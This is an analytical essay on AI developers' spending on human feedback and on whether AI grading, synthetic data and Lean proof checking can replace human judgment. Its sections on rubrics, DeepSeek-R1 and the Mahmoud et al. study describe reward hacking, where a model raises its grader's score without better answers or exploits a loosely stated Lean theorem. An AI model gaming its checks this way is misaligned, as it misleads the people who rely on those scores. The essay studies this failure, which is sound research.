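The figures for Anthropic's 2025 revenue and both companies' run rates come from Sacra. Mercor's quarterly split is an estimate based on its half-year revenue and how fast its run rate rose.

Mercor's sales have clearly grown more slowly than Anthropic's revenue in 2026. They held roughly steady relative to Anthropic's spending on compute in the one quarter for which a comparison is possible. In 2025, by contrast, Mercor's run rate rose 22-fold and Anthropic's rose ninefold. But Mercor started that year with almost nothing and picked up customers from Scale, so its growth then is a poor guide to what developers as a group were spending.

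The share for the whole industry is therefore unknown, and the evidence for 2026 suggests it is flat or falling. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because Mercor has many customers besides Anthropic, and Anthropic has grown exceptionally fast. Both comparisons also slightly understate the role of human data, because Anthropic's revenue, and presumably its compute bill, rise whenever customers use a finished model more. It would be better to compare human data with spending on training alone.

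The level of spending is easier to bound. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $560 million, came from developers of AI models. If all of that had come from Anthropic, it would equal 6% of Anthropic's compute costs. Adding Handshake's nearly $1 billion a year on the same assumption raises the figure to about 12%. The real figure for these two sellers must be lower, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also among Mercor's top customers, though Anthropic may also buy from Surge and others. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Mercor's revenue from all its customers that year was about 1% of that amount.

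The ratio could be flat even if machines can't easily replace the graders. In the formula from the second section, cost shares stay constant if both inputs grow at the same rate, whatever the elasticity of substitution (σ). Hours of grading seem to have grown about as fast as Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026, so the ratio could have stayed the same even if σ were very low. The data support only the narrower claim that developers who wanted more hours could get them without the price rising. Learning about σ would require data from a period when compute kept growing but grading hours did not.

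Such a period may come. Anthropic's commitments for future computing power and infrastructure come to at least $542 billion and could reach $567 billion, including up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX through 2029. In the second quarter of 2026, it was spending at a rate of about $22 billion a year. If the SpaceX deals alone come to about $35 billion a year, Anthropic's compute spending will more than double, and spending on human data would have to more than double to stay at the same ratio to compute.

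### How long the buying might last

Foody thinks demand will keep rising. In Foody (2026), *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, he writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. The same piece announced that investors had valued his company, Mercor, at $20 billion. He was addressing customers and investors, and Mercor is worth more if they believe him. His forecast may still be right, but it shouldn't count as independent evidence.

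Mercor's forecasts to investors are harder to reconcile with a lasting shortage of experts. It expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% next year and 56% in 2030, according to 茄子. Contractors would receive at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2030, compared with about 67 cents now. If experts were scarce, they should be able to demand a larger share. Mercor may be planning to sell more software with each hour of expert work, or it may expect to keep paying people less, but either would be difficult if experts were hard to find.

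Investors' valuations of Mercor are ambiguous evidence about demand. In October 2025 they valued the company at $10 billion, around twenty times its annualized revenue that autumn. In November 2026 the valuation was less than seven times annualized revenue. Investors expect a large business, but apparently one with slower growth than before or less secure revenue.

AI developers may also be rushing to record what experts know, and will buy much less human feedback once they have finished. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives some idea of how much work remains. It matches the prompts in 29 public benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, against an official list of American work tasks. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, about 5%. They include at least a few prompts for 29 of 36 computing occupations, but for only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

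Suppose writing rubrics and practice environments for one task costs $100,000. The remaining 17,900 tasks would then cost $1.8 billion, about seven months of Mercor's sales at October's rate. At $1 million each, they would take six years of sales. Both prices are invented. The map also leaves out developers' private tests, so less work probably remains than it shows. Models may also learn some tasks from practising related ones. But jobs change, and developers replace their data as their models improve, so the work may never be finished. Data on spending by field would help settle this. If developers already buy less feedback on programming than they did, while buying more in medicine, they are probably working through a finite list of tasks.

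The third possibility is that the boom depends on a few rich buyers. Hornstein, in *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, points out how exposed Mercor is to losing any of its big customers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a data breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Mercor's run rate still doubled in the four months or so to June, so other buyers more than made up for the loss. But those buyers could all cut back at once if investors lost interest in AI. OpenAI lost almost $21 billion on its operations in 2025 and could hardly have kept up its spending without investors. Anthropic is in a stronger position. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to Williams (2026), *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, and has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

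Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to add Chinese model developers as customers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of Micro1 and Scale have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, and Foody has denied helping anyone copy American models. The three companies are competitors, which may affect what each side says. Selling to more model developers would spread Mercor's risk, but demand would still depend on the same factors.

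Sales to ordinary companies might increase demand for human feedback. Mercor forecasts that it will earn more from AI start-ups and large companies than from model developers by 2028, and that developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. These customers want tests based on their own workflows and standards. A bank that lets an AI agent prepare its loan documents needs to know whether the agent follows that bank's policies, and it can't learn that from a rubric written for OpenAI. Demand would then grow with the number of companies that use agents and with how often they change their procedures. That market is much larger than a handful of developers, but demand would not grow with every loan, because the bank can use the same rubric for all of them.

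Foody draws a much bolder conclusion about growth. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, and he argues that the same ratio across the economy would point to close to double-digit GDP growth. But a ratio of costs can't show how much more a company produces, and this one leaves out Mercor's largest expense, its contractors. If 400 employees cost $250,000 each, their salaries come to $100 million a year and the AI models to $300 million, and Mercor pays its contractors more than that every three months.

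## Whether AI feedback and synthetic data can replace human input

AI developers have been able to buy more human feedback without paying more per hour. They can also reduce how much they need by using AI models to grade answers and write training examples, work that people used to do. Both methods still require some human input. The effect on growth depends on how much human judgment each unit of training still takes, and whether that amount keeps falling as developers train on more data.

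### Ten principles in place of thousands of labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used about ten written principles to train a model to avoid harmful answers. Ordinary RLHF would have used tens of thousands of human labels instead.

The researchers started with a model that was already helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. The model answered, then repeatedly criticised its answer according to a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it. The team then trained a model to imitate the final versions. In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each prompt, and an AI model picked the one that better fitted a principle. The team used those picks as preference data for a reward model, then ran reinforcement learning as usual. The method is now called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

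Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with the new method to models trained on human labels about harm. The comparison slightly favoured the new method because the crowdworkers were told to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, and the models trained on their labels had learned to dodge questions.

People still supplied all the labels about helpfulness. For harm, the human input no longer had to grow with the number of comparisons, because the same ten principles could be used for a thousand or a million. A developer that changes its mind about what is harmful can edit a principle instead of buying a new set of labels.

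*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested AI labels against human labels on equal terms, which Bai and colleagues had not done. The team, at Google, trained small versions of PaLM 2, the company's language model at the time, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful or harmless conversations. One set of models learned from human preferences and the other from the choices of a larger PaLM 2. The larger model saw every pair of answers twice, in both orders, because language models tend to favour an answer based on its position. People then judged the results.

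| Test | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The first two differences are small enough to be due to chance. Both methods also produced longer summaries, which raters tend to like. Correcting for length lowers the win rates for summaries to 61% and 59%, which still leaves the two methods about equal.

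Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human label 67 cents, at 2023 prices. Replacing expert labels could save much more. A lawyer who charges $150 an hour and takes ten minutes to compare two clauses costs $25 per label. But Lee and colleagues tested tasks that almost anyone can judge, so their results are weak evidence that AI labels would do as well in contract law.

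The AI labels matched people's choices on summaries only 78% of the time, and reward models trained on them predicted human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels (74% against 79%). The finished models were still equally good, probably because scattered errors partly cancel out over thousands of labels, whereas a consistent bias would not. Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no improvement, so more labels had apparently stopped helping on this task. Lee and colleagues still needed about 18,000 human ratings of the finished models' answers to establish these results, so RLAIF replaced people in training but not in testing.

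### Scores from an automatic check

For some work, a developer needs neither human nor AI opinions because a program can test the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes an experimental version of the model, R1-Zero, that was trained this way on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A simple program rewarded the model when its final answer matched the correct one or its code passed tests. Training with these verifiable rewards, and no human examples of how to reason, raised its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 16% to 78%.

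Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. The program therefore graded about 5.3 million answers, and nobody had to read them. People had written many of the questions and reference answers, but the program could grade any number of attempts against one reference answer, so the human input grew with the number of questions, not the number of attempts.

DeepSeek trained its main model, R1, on 26,000 mathematics questions, 25,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. Programs can check proofs if the model writes them in a formal language, so the range of work that a program can test is still growing.

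Writing and advice have no such test. For these, DeepSeek asked an earlier model to compare pairs of answers, four times per pair, and trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs where the difference was clear. It used this reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning. With more steps, the model could learn to raise its score without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Human annotators also rewrote samples of the model's reasoning in a more natural style. An AI model rewrote more samples in that style, and people checked the results.

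### Rubrics for work without a test

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to work that a program can't test, such as contracts. Suppose a lawyer writes three criteria for a liability clause: it caps the supplier's losses (5 points), it excludes fraud from the cap (3 points), and it names the insurance the supplier must hold (2 points). An AI grader decides which criteria a draft meets. A draft that meets the first and third scores 7 out of 10, and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely.

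A lawyer can spend an hour writing a rubric that is then used to grade every attempt at the same task. If the model makes 80 attempts during training, that hour comes to 45 seconds per attempt, and if it makes 800, less than five seconds. Rubrics also help where automatic tests exist. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that combined verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones and got better results than with either alone. It also covers rubrics that penalise bad reasoning in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

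The human input would shrink further if models could write the rubrics. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers. Human annotators wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the answers, and AI judges then chose the better answer using either that rubric or one they wrote themselves. Judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with the human rubrics. The models were good at checking explicit instructions but often missed implicit ones, such as including rest stops in a walking tour for elderly people.

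The gap is that large partly because of how the team chose the pairs. In many of them the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, and several judges without rubrics did worse than chance. Human rubrics would probably matter less on ordinary tasks. The finding more relevant to growth is that when Zhang and colleagues gave the judges more computing, accuracy kept improving with human rubrics but soon levelled off with rubrics the models wrote. In this test, computing complemented human judgment and could not make up for a poor rubric.

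But models may get better at writing rubrics by learning from human ones. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics missed detailed clinical criteria. They came closer to the human versions when the model could look up rubrics for similar questions or had trained on human examples. Similarity to a doctor's rubric doesn't prove that a rubric works as well. If these rubrics do work as well, a model could generalise from a few thousand human rubrics, as it does from a sample of human rankings in RLHF.

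### Why a good grader goes bad during training

A grader that rarely makes mistakes can still be a poor target for training. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5% of bad drafts. If a model makes 16 bad attempts at a task, and the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. Training then rewards the accepted draft and makes similar ones more common, so mistakes that were rare among ordinary drafts become frequent.

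Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured reward hacking at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model on medical and science questions, using an AI grader that applied a rubric to each answer. Three stronger models from different companies then graded the same answers. Whenever the training grader credited the model with meeting a new criterion, they checked whether all three stronger models marked that criterion as unmet.

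With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the share of wrong credits in medicine rose from 39% early in training to 65% at the end. The model's score kept rising, but the stronger models' marks for its answers levelled off. The grader often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely mentioned the right topic. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't rise.

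The stronger grader revealed a different fault in the rubrics themselves. The three reference models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 86% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid. A lawyer can easily list the clauses a contract needs, but can't list every way the contract could mislead.

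Scale sells human feedback, so it has a commercial interest in showing that automated grading falls short. The judges in the experiment were also AI models, though their marks agreed with those of human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. The rubrics came from an automated system, but that doesn't seem to explain the result. HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, also puts 76% of its weight on what an answer should contain, and the trained model got worse in the same way there.

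The amount of human input that training needs depends on how long a rubric stays valid. If it stayed valid however long the model practised, the lawyer's hour of work would be enough for any amount of training. But if the model finds a loophole after a few hundred steps, somebody has to notice it and add a criterion, so the human input grows with the length of training as well as the number of tasks. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal, computed from the model's own probabilities, that shows roughly when to stop training. Stopping then prevents the damage but doesn't supply the missing criterion.

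### Sending the hard cases to people

Many developers now split grading between AI and people, giving people the cases where AI graders are likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) uses a reward model to find AI labels that are probably mistaken. It reverses the most obvious mistakes automatically and sends the next most doubtful cases to people. In the first stage of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people carefully check a small set of comparisons, which AI models use as examples to label others. This stage concentrates on cases like those where the reward model errs or is unsure, and it produced about a million comparisons. A second, larger stage needs no further human supervision.

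*CropReward* (2026), a project on what makes a well-cropped photograph, uses a more cautious scheme. Five AI judges first vote on each set of options, and their level of agreement determines how many people label it: two if all five agree, four if one or two dissent, and six if the judges are more evenly split. People give every final label and never see the AI votes. For 106,995 pairs, this takes at least 214,000 human judgments, compared with 642,000 if six people labelled everything. The scheme therefore cuts human work by at most two-thirds, and that work still doubles whenever the number of pairs doubles. Skywork's second stage avoids this growth, but only if the labels from the first stage stay valid for the new pairs.

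The cautious scheme has an advantage when AI judges make the same mistakes. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) compared AI judges' ratings of programming agents' work with a human annotator's. On the relevance of an agent's conclusion to its task, the AI judges' scores correlated at 0.85 with each other but only 0.57 with the human's. If AI judges agree with one another more than with people, a unanimous vote can reflect a shared error, which people would never see under a rule that sends them only disputed cases.

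That evidence comes from a single annotator who spent about 27 seconds on each item, so haste may explain some of the gap. AI feedback can also be useful despite shared biases. Lee and colleagues found that a small model still improved when its grader was no larger than itself, and people preferred its summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. As a precaution, it is sensible for developers to send people a random sample of the easy cases too. If people disagree with the AI judges on 1% of these, the developer can leave the rest unchecked, but if they disagree on 20%, the judges need replacing.

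A developer with a fixed budget must decide how to split it between human and AI labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes an earlier method by Miranda and colleagues that predicts how good a reward model would be under different mixtures of the two, then chooses the best mixture. This treats the value of another human label as something to estimate for each batch of data. That value may be close to zero on easy comparisons, while a few labels on a new kind of task may be very valuable.

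### Copies of copies

All these methods concern grading, but a model can also produce the examples themselves. Synthetic data have a reputation for ruining the models trained on them, a problem that Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. If each new model learns from text generated by the previous one, rare things disappear first, and eventually the output has little variety.

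Suppose a training set holds 1,000 contracts, and one of them contains a clause about ships trapped in port by a war. A model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new contracts. The chance that none of them contains the clause is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If each later model trains only on the previous model's contracts, a lost clause never comes back, and one that survives the first round may be lost in the next. The chance that the clause is gone is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. A clause that appears in 100 of the original contracts is almost certain to survive ten rounds.

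Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on the previous one's output. When they kept none of the original text, later models became clearly worse at predicting real writing. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation continued with something about translation into more than 100 languages. Performance fell only slightly when they mixed in a random 10% of the original text each time.

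Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They tested two approaches, replacing the old data with new synthetic data in each round and adding the synthetic data to the old. Small language models got worse when the data was replaced but not when it accumulated. In the contract example, the clause about trapped ships would always remain in the training set if the old data were kept.

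For a simple statistical model, they proved how large the difference is. Let the error of the first model be 1. If each round's data replace the last, the error after n rounds is n, because each round adds the same amount of noise. If the data accumulate, the error is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds 1.65. Round n contributes only 1/n of the data, and because the error is squared, its noise counts for only 1/n². The table adds two comparisons. In one, the synthetic data replace the old but the dataset grows as fast as with accumulation. In the other, each round brings the same amount of new human data, which by the same formula cuts the error to roughly 1/n.

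| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Keep everything | Add new human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Keeping the original data therefore prevents a collapse and takes no further human work. By the hundredth round, human data make up only 1% of the total. But unfiltered synthetic data can't replace new human data, because a model can't learn more about real contracts from its own imitations of them. After ten rounds, the model that kept everything has about 15 times the error of a model with fresh human data, and slightly more error than it had after the first round.

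Later work is less optimistic than Gerstgrasser and colleagues about mixing real and synthetic data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result that collapse can persist with such mixtures, and suggests that models may need fresh real data in each round. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability depends on a high enough share of real data. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call it collapse only if the error keeps growing, while others also count a lasting loss of quality. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiments, image models trained on photographs of faces kept the main differences between people but lost details such as glasses, even when the original photographs stayed in the training set.

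Developers can avoid much of this by selecting which model outputs they keep. DeepSeek had its model write several answers to each reasoning problem, discarded the wrong ones, and collected about 600,000 training examples this way. These examples are also synthetic, but they contain information the model lacked when it wrote them, namely which of its answers were right.

### Tasks that a model sets itself

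If a check can supply the missing information, people may not need to write the questions either. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model both invent programming tasks and solve them. In each task, the model had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fit example inputs and outputs. Running the code shows whether the task makes sense and whether the answer is right.

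The model also earns a reward for inventing useful tasks. If it solves a new task in a fraction p of its attempts, the reward is 1 − p, except that a task it never solves earns nothing. A task solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved every time earns zero. This steers the model towards tasks that are hard but possible, and the tasks get harder as it improves.

The resulting model scored an average of 1.8 points higher on programming and mathematics tests than similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Larger models improved more, with gains of 5.7 points for one with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Practice in programming also improved mathematics scores, although none of the invented tasks were mathematics problems.

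Human work went into the experiment before training began, since the starting models had learned from a vast amount of human writing and Zhao and colleagues designed the task format. After that, each further task took no human time. On this kind of work, human input per unit of training can fall towards zero. The experiment is from 2025 and used small models, so its scores are a poor guide to what is possible now. The approach is still limited by the kind of check available, because running a program shows what it does but not whether a customer likes it.

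### What only people know

A machine can learn many things through tests, without asking anyone, such as whether code runs, a proof is valid, or a new alloy cracks under load. More computing or more laboratories can produce more of this information. In time, it may include much of what experts now supply. For example, if a lawyer's rubric rewards a clause because such clauses hold up in court, a machine could learn this from court records, although it would have to wait for rulings on new clauses.

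Other information exists only in people, such as how much risk a company's owners will accept, whether patients would trade a longer life for a more comfortable one, and what a town wants to do with an empty site. A model can predict these preferences from past choices, often very well, but it can check its predictions only against what people say and do. Simulating a million customers adds no evidence about the real ones, just as accumulating more synthetic data doesn't reduce the error.

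Some human input doesn't require paid hours of judgment. Customers reveal some of what they want when they edit a draft, return a product or cancel a subscription, and companies collect these records in the ordinary course of business. The records can mislead, as satisfaction ratings do for the tutoring system that gives away the answers. They are also scarce for choices people rarely make, such as whether to have surgery or adopt a constitution. For these choices, somebody has to ask people directly, and those people have to spend time thinking about their answers.

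### How large a sample has to be

A random sample is usually enough to find out what people prefer without asking everybody. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of people prefer a short summary of a contract to a detailed one. With n people in the sample, the margin of error is at most about 1/√n. A hundred people give an answer to within 10 percentage points, a thousand to within 3, and ten thousand to within 1. The first thousand answers therefore reduce the error far more than the next nine thousand do.

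The number of contracts doesn't appear in this formula. A sample of a thousand people is as accurate for a billion summaries as for a million, so for a given question the human input needn't grow with output at all. It grows with the number of separate questions and with how often people change their minds:

answers needed per year = questions × people per question × times asked per year.

An annual survey that put each of 10,000 questions to 1,000 people would collect 10 million answers a year. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an experiment on combining human and AI ratings, people gave about 25 ratings an hour. At that pace, the survey would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 people working full-time for a year. Harder questions would take longer, but even ten times as many workers would be less than half the number of contractors Mercor had in early 2026.

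AI graders can further reduce the number of human answers needed, but they can't eliminate the need for them. A developer can have a model predict a million answers, ask people about a random few hundred of those cases, and correct the model's average by the average difference between its answers and theirs. If the model matches people's answers 90% of the time on a question that divides them evenly, about 400 people give the accuracy that would otherwise take 1,000. If it matches only 78% of the time, as on Lee and colleagues' summaries, this simple correction still needs about 880. The reduction depends heavily on the grader's accuracy, and measuring that accuracy also requires people.

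An average can hide what a small group wants. In a sample of 1,000, a group that makes up 1% of the population has about ten members, and the margin of error for that group is over 30 percentage points. *Who Should We Listen to More?* directs a limited number of human questions to the comparisons that would most improve results across people with different preferences. A company that wants to serve a hundred such groups separately needs roughly a hundred samples.

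The main uncertainty is therefore how fast the number of questions grows. If the economy becomes a hundred times larger by producing more of the same things, the 200 workers in the example are still enough. If it also has ten times as many kinds of product, it needs 2,000 workers, and output per hour of judgment has still risen tenfold. Human input has to grow as fast as output only if the number of questions does. That could happen if growth consists mainly of new and customised products, though a model that has learned people's tastes in a thousand products should need fewer human answers about the next one.

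Samples are much less useful for estimating the rate of rare disasters than for learning people's tastes. If people inspect 3,000 contracts and find no ruinous mistake, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand. To be as confident that it is below one in a million, they would have to inspect three million and again find none. If the economy produces ten times as many contracts but can tolerate no more ruinous ones than before, the acceptable rate falls to a tenth of what it was, and the sample has to be ten times as large.

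## Whether checking AI work gets cheaper

No one would check three million contracts if each took a lawyer an hour. If a program could check one per second, a single computer would finish in about five weeks and a thousand computers in less than an hour. How much human judgment limits growth therefore depends on the cost of each check, which has recently fallen much faster for some kinds of work than for others.

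### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes most people several minutes. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes seconds, because the answer contains everything a checker needs. A medical plan doesn't contain everything needed to check it. A second doctor can see whether the plan contradicts itself or departs from accepted practice, but to judge whether it will work, she has to either repeat the reasoning, which may take as long as writing the plan, or wait to see what happens to the patient.

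The table compares four kinds of work. The entries are rough orders of magnitude.

| Work | Time to check | Delay before the truth appears | Cost of an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in a formal language | Minutes to hours of computing, plus a person's time to read the statement | Almost none | Later results that rely on it may fail |
| Large code change | Minutes for tests, days or weeks for a human reader | Seconds for a crash, years for a security hole | Anything from an annoyed user to a stolen database |
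| Medical plan | Minutes to hours of a doctor's time | Days to years | Injury or death |
| Research proposal | Ten minutes to a few hours | Weeks to years | Wasted money, and a better project that nobody tried |

The value of a check also depends on how often the work is wrong. Suppose a lawyer charges $150 to check a contract and catches 80% of serious mistakes, each of which would cost the company $100,000. The check pays for itself only if more than about one draft in 530 contains such a mistake. If a better model reduces the rate from one draft in 100 to one in 1,000, the company should no longer check every contract, even though each check still costs $150. It would still have to check some of them to find out how often mistakes now occur.

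### What a proof checker takes over

Mathematics has gone furthest in replacing human checkers. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that this computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result.

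Reading the results costs more. If a specialist spent a 40-hour week on each manuscript at $100 an hour, reading would cost $4,000 per paper, and the whole release would take about 29,000 hours, or fourteen years of full-time work for one person. That isn't much work if divided among all the world's mathematicians, but few people can follow any given paper quickly. This helps explain why Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, predicts that mathematicians will need years to make sense of the release.

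The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Mistakes can spread because the manuscripts use each other's results. One manuscript settles a famous question about which equations have solutions in fractions, and it depends on two others from the same release. If each of the three had a 2% chance of a fatal error, the proof would have about a 6% chance of failing.

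None of the withdrawn papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a program can test each one mechanically, so nobody has to follow the proof to know that it is valid. If a sign error ruins the argument, the program rejects the proof. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the language. Leech and colleagues counted 42% with a complete certificate.

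Until this year, translating a proof into Lean was slow work for experts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, describes how quickly that changed. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks, but the translations were full of errors. In September a team of Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted it. By November the same job took 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math has since translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no person had fully understood. The company found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

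The Fermat proof is 13 million lines long, and checking it by hand could have taken a career. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, tried to check it on his own computer but ran out of memory. He needed more hardware, and the check ran on a machine with 96 processor cores that Anthropic lent him.

### What Lean leaves to people

Lean checks that a proof proves the statement in the code, but someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement, but a mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is dangerous. If someone asked a model to find whole numbers with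 a³ + b³ = c³ and forgot to exclude zero, the model could answer with three zeros and Lean would accept them.

Some statements take much longer to check than others. OpenAI's release includes a nine-line statement of a major result on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. The statement uses a definition from Lean's standard library, which experts have checked. Stating a famous geometry problem called the Hodge conjecture in Lean requires more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof worked, because a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false.

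Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the paper could easily be misled. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the other Lean statements with their papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect mismatches.

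A larger-scale example is Left to Solve, a public website that lists 45,232 open problems and invites people to point their AI agents at them. News reports in December put the number solved at 2,616. *SP-03* (2026), a post on Richard DeMillo's blog Number 10, objects that thousands of the accepted proofs need further review, and that reviewers have already classed many as answering the wrong question. DeMillo is a computer scientist who has criticised machine-checked proof since the 1970s, and the post doesn't count the failures. Still, Lean can't detect when a proof answers the wrong question.

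The remaining human work should grow much more slowly than the number of proofs. Once people have checked a definition of the zeta function, a million theorems can use it, and a two-line theorem statement takes the same time to read whether its proof is a thousand lines long or 13 million. The hours people spend checking then depend on how many new concepts mathematicians introduce.

### Do people have to understand the result?

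DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think that a theorem becomes knowledge only after people have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their thinking, so checking the statements would not solve the problem. This process takes human attention, which is finite, and large numbers of unreadable proofs use it up.

Some experts who like Lean share part of this worry. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. In February 2026 a company produced Lean code for a theorem about packing spheres in high dimensions, and the mathematicians already working on it found that cleaning up the code was more trouble than starting again. But they also describe how much Lean helped when OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid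 flow. The written proof was mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that it was correct.

DeMillo and Lipton's argument implies a limit on economic growth only if results are useless until people understand them. Most people who rely on encryption have never read a proof about it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's papers would find new uses for them, some practical. He adds that people could leave both the understanding and the applications to AI, though he would regret that. If AI can do both, a shortage of human attention limits what mathematicians know, but the economy can still use the results.

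### Searching ordinary papers for mistakes

Most mathematics is still written in ordinary prose, which Lean can't read, but AI models can read it and have become useful for finding errors in it. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, extracted the main theorems of recent papers and looked for counterexamples. The task is well chosen because a counterexample is hard to find but usually easy to confirm.

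| Worst problem reported | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1.5% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| A gap in the wording, though the intent is clear | 28% | 22% |
| No counterexample found | 36% | 61% |

The improvement probably means many authors now run such a check before they post a paper. It could also mean that AI wrote more of the recent papers and that models are worse at spotting errors in AI-written arguments. The 1.5% figure is very rough because it represents only two papers, but the fall in minor errors is less likely to be due to chance.

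Checking a paper can take little human time if the model raises few false alarms. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, including one of his own, and all five mistakes were real. He had to study five passages instead of a few dozen papers. This result is encouraging but doesn't prove much, since a checker whose flags were right only 55% of the time would get five out of five about once in twenty tries. The result also doesn't show how many mistakes the model missed.

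### Tests, rewrites and review queues

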